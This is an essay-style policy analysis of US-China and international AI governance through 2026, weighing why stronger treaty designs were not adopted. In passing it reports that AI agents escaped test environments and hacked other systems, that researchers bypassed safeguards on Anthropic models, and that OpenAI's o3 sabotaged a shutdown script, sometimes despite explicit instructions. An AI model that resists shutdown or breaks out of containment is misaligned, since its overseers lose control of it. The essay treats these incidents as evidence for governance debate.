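Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is the closest the two countries have come to a mutual restriction on AI, but it covers military use and does not limit how capable AI systems may become.

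Its scope is also unclear. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions". The first wording would bar a drone from choosing its own target, while the second would allow it as long as a person had ordered the wider operation. Either version would be hard to audit, because a drone looks the same from outside whether or not a human approves each shot.

The United States and China continued to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

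The table compares these bodies by the four tasks of an institution for mutual restraint. It includes the European Commission because the Commission has much stronger powers over companies than the other bodies.

| Body | Making rules | Carrying them out | Auditing | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assesses evidence, recommends nothing | None | None | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion only | None | None | None |
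| AI summits | Voluntary declarations | Left to each government | None | None |
| WAICO | None announced | Plans to help developing countries use AI | None announced | None announced |
| Pax Silica | Non-binding declaration | Pays for supply-chain projects | Planned pilot to trace shipments | None |
| US-China talks | Reported pledge on human involvement in military decisions | Left to each government | Planned exchange of testing methods | None |
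| European Commission | Detailed guidance under binding EU law | Supervises developers that sell in the EU | Can demand documents and test models | Fines and removal from the market |

### What the European Commission can do to a company

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026.

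Suppose an American company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and sells it in France. The law works roughly like this:

1. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The company must notify the Commission, test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.
2. The Commission can demand documents. If they are not enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can ask for the source code.
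3. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to fix the problem, restrict the model or take it off the European market.
4. It can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined €1.5 billion. That would hurt, but a company that expected superintelligence to earn it trillions might pay rather than comply. Losing the European market would be a heavier penalty, at least for a company that makes its money by selling access to its models.

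The EU's arrangement has much of the separation of powers that MIRI's draft lacks. Elected legislators and national ministers made the law, the Commission applies it, and judges can overrule the Commission. No member state can veto a fine to protect its own company. But the members were close partners long before they regulated AI, so their success is weak evidence that the United States and China could share such a system.

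The Act does not limit how much computation a company may use. It also exempts military and national security AI, and research on models not yet on the market. A company could train a superintelligence in Texas, use it only inside its own laboratory and remain largely outside the Commission's authority.

Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, may soon test the research exemption. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open them as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such testing, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the Commission, the world's strongest AI regulator, has little authority over the testing stage, when a dangerous model is most likely to escape.

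### The June 2026 shutdown

In June 2026, the American government showed that it could cut off worldwide access to a frontier model in a day. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the sequence of events.

Security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive told Bessent about it. On 12 June, after about 24 hours of hurried discussion, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

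The order's legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick relied on a 2018 export law, but a model on an American server stays in the United States even when someone in Brazil uses it. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, seems to be wrong to blame the shutdown on the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. The order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before a release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence ten days later.

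The episode is good evidence that a state can restrict its own companies quickly, but the government gave up every safeguard against abuse to do so. One department decided what was dangerous, judged the evidence in private and imposed the penalty. The evidence came from another technology company, and the Pentagon had been in a public quarrel with Anthropic since March. Rasser does not claim that the order was retaliation, and his criticism does not depend on it, because even a justified order would have looked arbitrary to anyone who could not see the reasons.

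Foreign users had even less say. A hospital in Nairobi that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access because of a letter between two parties in the United States, and would have had no right to appeal.

The shutdown did very little to slow the AI race. It blocked access to two finished models, but Anthropic still had the weights, and developers in other countries did not have to stop anything. Even if the order had halted all of Anthropic's research, 18 days would have used up only about a tenth of the six-month lead over China that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025. The shutdown also gave Beijing little reason to restrain itself in return, because an outsider could not easily tell whether Washington was worried about AI or annoyed with one company.

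Rasser proposes a permanent American agency that would review security risks by a standard process. It would have new legal powers for emergencies and be protected from industry and politicians. Allied countries could eventually recognise one another's reviews. That would be a sensible start on something like Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, but it would leave China outside unless the American and Chinese governments agreed on more.

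### Voluntary American commitments

The American government has mostly asked companies to cooperate. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the June executive order gives the centre's parent agency only a consulting role, and that it is unclear whether the order's early-access scheme will connect with these tests.

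In October 2026 the White House and several leading AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a voluntary path towards an industry standard for frontier AI. Londono considers it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves important questions open.

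Voluntary commitments can spread good practice as long as companies expect to benefit from it. They are least reliable when restraint would hurt a company's business, for example if the company had to delay a release while its competitors went ahead.

### Who asked for more in 2026

Some of the clearest requests for binding rules came from the people who would have to obey them. In June and July the heads of three leading AI companies each published a plan, and Görgen compares them:

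| Author | Model for the plan | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The American aviation regulator | Mandatory outside testing above a compute threshold, with power to block releases and fine companies |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The securities industry's self-regulator | An industry-funded body that sees models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily |
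| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The International Atomic Energy Agency | An American-led forum that sets standards and gives access to AI to countries that follow them |

Görgen, an adviser in Brazil's government, objected that the companies were designing their own regulators. He is right to be suspicious of a body that the industry pays for. His objection is weaker against Amodei's plan, which would let a government block releases, including Anthropic's, although large companies could afford the testing more easily than small ones. China is unlikely to accept standards from a forum led by Washington, so Altman's plan would do more to organise America's partners than to restrain its main rival.

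Employees went further than their employers on international cooperation. On 28 July, more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" the development of AI by AI systems. They asked for the means to slow down, which is less than asking for a pause. Still, a government that wanted a treaty would need those tools first, and much of the equipment for auditing AI chips is still at the research stage.

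The issue reached the UN General Assembly in September. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) summarises that week's events. After AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". On the same day, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing". Altman, Amodei and the head of Hugging Face, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that countries should cooperate, use common testing standards and disclose incidents more fully.

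Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week. Three days later, his government announced its dialogue and incident channel with China. He was evidently willing to discuss AI with a rival but not to give an international body authority over it.

Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for pacing but thought they were not practical enough. He wanted every country to require licences before companies develop or release AI, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and stop work on AI that improves itself. A country could also shut unsafe companies out of its market, as the EU already can. Small countries could adopt these measures without waiting for a treaty, but most have no frontier developers to license, and a company might accept losing a small market.

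In November, Amodei proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models and let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, and the government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

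The waiting period needs Chinese participation more than any other part. If only American companies waited, a single 90-day delay would use up about half of a six-month lead, and they would have to wait again for every big advance.

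## Why governments have not adopted the stronger designs

Like Amodei's waiting period, most of the stronger designs need rival governments to act together. By December 2026 none of these designs was in force. Governments rarely explain why they have ignored a proposal, so the evidence is mostly what officials say about AI in general and what they do. Several explanations fit that evidence, and more than one may be right.

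### Whether governments believe in the danger

The simplest explanation is that governments don't think AI is dangerous enough to justify a strong international authority. In February 2025 the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Three months later the Commerce Department withdrew a rule on exporting AI chips, arguing that it "would have stifled American innovation". *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) treats Vance's speech as the turning point in the administration's policy.

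Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop developing it. They have an incentive to present their treaty as achievable, so this admission is good evidence. They also predict that leaders would act if they understood the danger, but nobody has tested that.

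By September 2026 many officials sounded more worried. After OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'*, 2026). Yet the main agreement between the United States and China that month was for a dialogue and an incident channel.

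In Britain, too, there has been far more concern than action. In its National AI Strategy, quoted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the government says it takes the long-term risk from AI with the wrong goals "seriously". In a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, a former defence secretary compares superintelligence with nuclear war and calls for a ban. But the bill to prohibit superintelligence that reached Parliament in September 2026 came from a Labour MP, Alex Sobel, and the campaign group ControlAI had drafted it, according to UnHerd (2026).

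Politicians' short terms may partly explain why governments have not adopted the stronger designs, although this is a guess about their motives. Suppose a minister accepts a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over the next twenty years. If the risk is the same every year, only about 2 percent falls within a four-year term, while the quarrels over a treaty would begin at once.

Scher and colleagues reply that governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry. That is true, but engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail, while experts still disagree about whether superintelligence would be dangerous. The UnHerd commentary doubts the danger because humanity has survived plagues, volcanoes, ice ages and nuclear bombs, but that record is very little evidence about a machine that nobody has built.

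### The fear of losing an advantage

A government can believe a technology is dangerous and still refuse to restrain itself if it thinks it would lose too much. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that history supports this fear because, as they read it, great powers have never clearly held back from developing an important military technology unless they had a substitute for it.

The paper tests the claim on biological weapons, weapons in space and missile defence. Chemical weapons belong in the test too, but the paper mentions them only in its list of precedents.

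| Treaty | What it restricts or restricted | What states could use instead | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Placing nuclear weapons in orbit | Missiles on land and at sea | Still in force |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making and storing the weapons | Nuclear weapons | The Soviet Union broke it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Mainly deploying missile defences | The threat of nuclear retaliation | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
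| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Developing, making, storing and using the weapons | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Members destroyed their declared stockpiles, but some cheated |

Biological weapons fit the claim fairly well. British analysts thought they would add a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb", and they could also infect the side that used them. The treaty banning them has no inspections, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think states signed anyway because cheating would not have threatened their security much. But the Soviet Union went on developing these weapons, so it must have seen some value in them. Its conduct still supports the broader point that a great power will not give up a weapon it wants just because it has signed a treaty.

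Missile defence is a harder case. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited deployment rather than development, and that the defences available then would not have changed the strategic balance. But the treaty also banned the development of sea-, air- and space-based defences. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the technology began to look useful and the United States withdrew. A similar delay for superintelligence would give Scher and colleagues much of what they want.

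The ban on chemical weapons does not refute the claim either, because great powers had other ways to deter and defeat their enemies. But it is a counterexample to the same paper's broader statement that no treaty since the mid-nineteenth century offers a precedent for verifiable limits on major powers, since the United States, Russia and China all accepted the ban and its inspections. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* adds that the chemical and biological treaties matter even though states have violated them.

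So the claim still holds, but it is weaker than it sounds because few technologies are powerful enough to count. If there had been five, and states had a 20 percent chance of restricting each one, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that they restricted none. The word "substitute" can also be applied loosely. Almost every weapon has an alternative that does part of its job, so it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever states gave up had a substitute.

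Whether superintelligence has a substitute depends on what a state wants superintelligence for. Under MIRI's draft, states could keep using existing AI, and nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion. That might satisfy a government that only wants to be safe, but it would not satisfy one that wants to dominate its rivals or expects a rival's superintelligence to make its own nuclear weapons useless.

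Superintelligence might also resemble biological weapons, because if its makers could not control it, it would endanger them as much as their enemies. A government that expected this would lose little advantage by giving it up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also explain why nuclear powers eventually accepted limits on their warheads. Once each side could retaliate after any attack, another warhead added little. Nobody knows whether AI will reach a similar point, at which a somewhat better system is no longer worth much extra risk.

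States are also less willing to accept restraint when they expect to win the race. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth nothing, and mutual restraint is worth 6 to each side. A state that thinks it has an even chance of winning expects 5 from racing and prefers restraint, while one that thinks it has a 70 percent chance expects 7 and prefers to race. If the United States and China both put their own chances at 70 percent, both will refuse a treaty, although at least one of them must be overestimating its chances.

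Leaders have underestimated rivals before, as when President Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would "never" build an atomic bomb, although Oppenheimer had argued that it soon would. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that limits would be easiest to agree on before any country gets far ahead.

American policy gives this explanation more direct support. The government called its July 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*, and it further restricted China's access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its technological lead under their treaty, so an American official can oppose it for that reason without misunderstanding it.

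### A technology that everyone uses

Many of the stronger designs borrow from nuclear arms control, and critics think this makes them unsuitable for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons.

Governments could restrict nuclear technology without disrupting most of the economy because nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy. AI is useful in almost every industry, so restricting it could cause wider disruption.

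AI is also harder to keep from others than nuclear weapons are. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, but a trained model is software that people can copy. AI's nearest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chip, and smugglers have already taken many to China. Chinese companies may eventually learn to make the best chips themselves.

The last difference is that even one old nuclear bomb changes how other states treat its owner, whereas AI gains military value gradually as it improves.

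These objections are good ones against a general ban on advanced AI, but weaker against a ban on superintelligence, which would still let people use AI in hospitals and factories. The AI Frontiers article accepts that superintelligence might give the first country to build it a lasting advantage, which would make it more like nuclear weapons, but also calls superintelligence an "ambiguous and unproven concept". So this disagreement, too, is partly about whether the danger is real.

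The International Atomic Energy Agency, the international agency people most often propose as a model, has a different weakness. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) explains that the agency promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects civil sites in states without nuclear weapons to stop those states from turning nuclear material into weapons. If an AI agency copied this arrangement and treated the United States and China like the existing nuclear powers, it would inspect mainly the countries least likely to build superintelligence.

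*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI to nuclear technology and finds that the comparison can be useful even where the two differ. It gives researchers concepts for describing a rivalry and examples of what has failed, and it makes ambitious plans easier to discuss. For example, the 1946 plan could control bombs by controlling uranium, and trying to apply the same approach to chips reveals that better training methods would weaken the control.

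Private ownership is another difference, and its effect is harder to judge. Companies could lose a great deal of money under a treaty. In January 2025 the chip maker Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in one day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Investors would probably react even more strongly to a ban on frontier training. Türk told the UN Human Rights Council that delay benefits only the big technology companies, "their owners and enablers", according to New Vision's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026).

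Companies are easier to control than armies. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states often break treaties, while even countries without leading AI companies can fine a multinational billions of dollars. Governments might therefore find it easier to agree on AI while companies still do most of the development. That could change if governments saw how far behind they were and started large projects of their own.

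All this helps explain why a treaty on AI would be hard to write and burdensome to keep. There is less evidence that the nuclear comparison has discouraged governments, and Hatz notes that policymakers already use it.

### People who reject the aim

Some opponents would not want a treaty even if it were easy to write. Dodge and Hochberg, who accuse China of planning to cheat in their paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, also argue that the United States and China want incompatible world orders, and that states compete over technology because of such political conflicts. In their view, an AI agreement would leave the conflict in place. They add that China is behind in AI models and chips, so it would benefit from a treaty that slowed everyone else while it sped up.

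They also think inspection is impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email without changing anything an inspector could count. They cite President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which shared nuclear technology for civilian use from the 1950s. Some of that technology and some of the people the programme trained ended up in weapons programmes.

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips, chip-making machines, cloud services and expertise, press its allies to do the same, and develop AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates suggesting that the West's control of the necessary technology might last five to ten years.

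The history they cite is a fair warning, but parts of their argument conflict. They say nobody can inspect or cap computing power, yet they want to control chips that companies have already sold, which would require much of the tracking that auditors need. Their point about the legal brief also applies to how people use a finished model. Inspectors could still look for large groups of chips under a limit on training.

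Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence on AI behaviour creates a more serious problem. In tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is very important. But denying them to China would not stop an American system from escaping American control, and developing AI as fast as possible would leave less time to prevent that.

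Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists associated with Princeton University, object to strong restrictions because they think drastic measures to prevent an uncontrollable superintelligence could make things much worse. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that society should deal with catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

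Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, gives three signs that a measure is extraordinary: it acts before anyone has shown the harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for it, and bypasses the normal process of government. MIRI's treaty has the first two, but it need not have the third if legislatures approve it in the usual way.

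Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions gain little time, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They would rather protect the likely targets of attacks. Governments could, for example, pay experts to find flaws in hospital software and require companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures would help against human attackers as well as AI. A restriction depends on a single barrier, which a cheaper training method could break.

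They also cite the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software. Officials feared the software would help criminals, but courts and later governments rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

This argument is strong for ordinary cyberattacks but weaker for loss of control. Better software security might keep an escaped AI out of some computers, but it would not necessarily protect people from a system much cleverer than they are. Scher and colleagues add that some attacks may be too hard to defend against, and that even good defences might come too late.

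Governments can pursue both resilience and restriction, but they have been slow to adopt either. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the slow and divided American political system, which makes it hard to pass laws and coordinate agencies. If governments have also neglected much easier measures such as bug-hunting and DNA screening, general inertia probably explains part of their failure to build institutions for mutual restraint.

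People who believe AI is dangerous do not always support restraint. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on LessWrong, rejects Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI is normal technology but says their policy may be right. It argues that because AI is so unusual, the West must keep control of the technology and must not slow its defences while its rivals improve their attacks. Scher and colleagues hope that leaders will stop once they understand the danger, but some might hurry instead.

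David Sacks directed his charge of "regulatory capture" at Amodei's plan for pacing AI. The charge has some merit. If outside testing cost $20 million for each model, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it on one test, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40 percent. An established company might welcome such a rule because it would keep competitors out. But the charge makes little sense against MIRI's treaty, which would stop the largest companies from training new frontier models.

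### Whether the proposals lack a sponsor

It is also possible that governments have not so much rejected the stronger designs as never considered them properly. This explanation is mostly conjecture.

Many campaigners argue for a ban before they describe the institution that would run it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (September 2026) urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot". This is a sensible way to start a campaign, because far more people will sign a petition against superintelligence than will read a proposal for a council's voting rules. But a minister who agrees with the petition still has to decide who will carry out inspections and who will be subject to them.

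Campaigners have given institutions some attention. Miotti's own group published *A Narrow Path*. The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* calls for a UN framework convention on AGI and a study of whether a UN agency is feasible, but it does not draft a constitution for one.

Few people seem to work full-time on the constitutional questions, such as who appoints the judges and how a member can appeal, though there is no good count of them. If there is a shortage, it could be a result of low demand from governments rather than a cause.

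The lack of a mandate is easier to observe. In 1946 both the UN's Atomic Energy Commission and the American consultants had orders to propose a system of control. The new UN bodies on AI have no such orders, and neither the United States nor China has publicly told any official to negotiate a joint limit on training, though officials may be working on one in secret.

A mandate would require an official to respond to the existing proposals. An official with six months to produce a draft would have to choose between a veto and a majority vote, and could ask auditors what they were able to check. But a mandate would not guarantee success, since the negotiators of 1946 had mandates and still failed.

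MIRI's draft also suggests that missing detail is not the main obstacle. It has voting rules, deadlines and definitions, but a year after its publication, no announced negotiation had used it as a basis. A year is a short time in diplomacy, so this is only modest evidence.

### What past success shows

Supporters answer that people have learned to govern global risks before. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, give nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as examples. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the organisation that carries out the chemical weapons ban. Robinson had earlier told The Elders, a group of former leaders, that AI needed "binding, globally agreed regulations" rather than voluntary deals.

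Their best nuclear example may be the spread of the bomb. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara expected that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any. The United States and the Soviet Union had seen the danger and worked together on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War.

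The two superpowers were mainly restraining other countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues think treaties that do this are easier to create because they protect the strongest states' advantage. A ban on superintelligence would require those states to restrain themselves.

The United States and the Soviet Union both helped to eradicate smallpox, but neither gave up any power over the other by vaccinating people. Their success shows that rivals can work together against a common threat, but it does not show that they will give up a technology they are competing to build.

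The Global Governance Forum (2024), which supports stronger institutions, says that humanity may have survived weapons of mass destruction because of good governance, luck or both. The past therefore gives some hope, mostly for limits that let great powers feel secure.

### A treaty in stages

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept their whole treaty at once. They describe six stages as one possible path rather than a recommendation.

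| Stage | Main steps | Closest match by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First promises | Leaders' declaration, a promise not to be first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and early chip tracking | Reported pledge on human involvement in military decisions |
| 2. Regular exchange | Secure channels, confidential yearly reports and advance notice of large training runs | Agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel |
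| 3. Negotiated limits | Talks on training and research limits, with trials of chip monitoring | None announced |
| 4. Treaty | The full agreement takes effect | None |
| 5. Preparation | Research on controlling AI, and plans for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power | No joint programme announced |
| 6. Superintelligence | Careful development with safeguards | None |

The United States and China have taken small steps that resemble parts of the first two stages, which supports the idea that rivals can begin without trusting each other. Scher and colleagues also list measures governments can take now, such as locating the world's chips, funding trials of verification equipment and avoiding secret data centres. These would be useful even if nobody signed the full treaty.

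But the early stages are easy partly because they restrain so little. A government can answer a hotline and keep building the technology. In the third stage it has to limit its own companies, and success with hotlines is weak evidence that it will.

Going in stages also takes time. If each of the first three stages lasted two years and training methods became three times as efficient every year, the same amount of computation would do 729 times as much work by the time the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues warn against waiting until dangerous models exist. The plan therefore needs governments to move through the early stages much faster than they usually do in arms control, or to accept temporary limits along the way.

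### Why public concern may not be enough

Supporters can also point to public opinion. Polling in October 2026 found that 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports building it.

The poll shows that a politician could ask for slower development without defying most voters, but not that those voters want any particular institution. Someone may think AI is moving too fast because of job losses, children's use of chatbots or electricity bills, and a treaty on superintelligence would be poorly suited to those worries.

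People who share the same worry about AI can want different remedies. Suppose that of 100 voters, 24 want American licences for AI companies, 22 want a treaty with China, 18 want a complete ban and 36 want no new limits. Then 64 want to slow AI down, but if each of them supports only their favourite remedy, every remedy has fewer supporters than doing nothing.

Support might shrink further once people heard the details. A voter may like the idea of inspecting Chinese data centres but dislike the idea of Chinese officials interviewing American researchers. Public concern could also be widespread but weak. A company that expects a treaty to cost it billions will lobby against it every week, while most voters have many other concerns.

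In the United States, a treaty also needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 votes if all 100 take part. If senators held the same views as the public on the speed of AI development, and all those who thought it too fast voted for the treaty, it would fall three votes short. American opinion would also have no direct effect on the Chinese government.

Public pressure could still help, either by pushing a president to give somebody a mandate or by making the early stages more popular. It is most likely to help if campaigners ask for something specific, such as a joint trial of chip monitoring by a set date.

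### Which explanations have the best evidence

The explanations overlap, so any ranking is rough. By the strength of the evidence, this order seems most reasonable:

1. **Fear of losing an advantage.** Official plans, export controls and the history of arms control all support it. It explains American behaviour best and applies much less to countries with no lead to protect.
2. **Doubt about the danger.** Official statements from 2025 and the admission by Scher and colleagues are good evidence. It explains less after September 2026, when many officials expressed alarm and still did not propose a strong authority.
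3. **Rejection of the aim.** President Trump has openly rejected an international scheme to govern AI. It is much less clear whether the arguments of Dodge and Hochberg, or of Kapoor and Narayanan, influenced any government.
4. **The differences between AI and nuclear technology.** They are real and make a treaty harder to design, but there is little direct evidence that they decided any government's policy.
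5. **Neglect of the institutions.** The missing mandate is visible, but the claim that more designers or a better campaign would have changed the result is a guess.

The top two reasons are hard to separate, because a government that wants to win a race has an incentive to play down its dangers. Finland and Norway offer a partial test, because they have no leading AI companies to protect. They led the 22 countries that declared in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control, but they produced only a declaration. They may have doubted that anything stronger would work without the United States and China. If so, the great powers' fear of losing an advantage was holding back smaller countries too.
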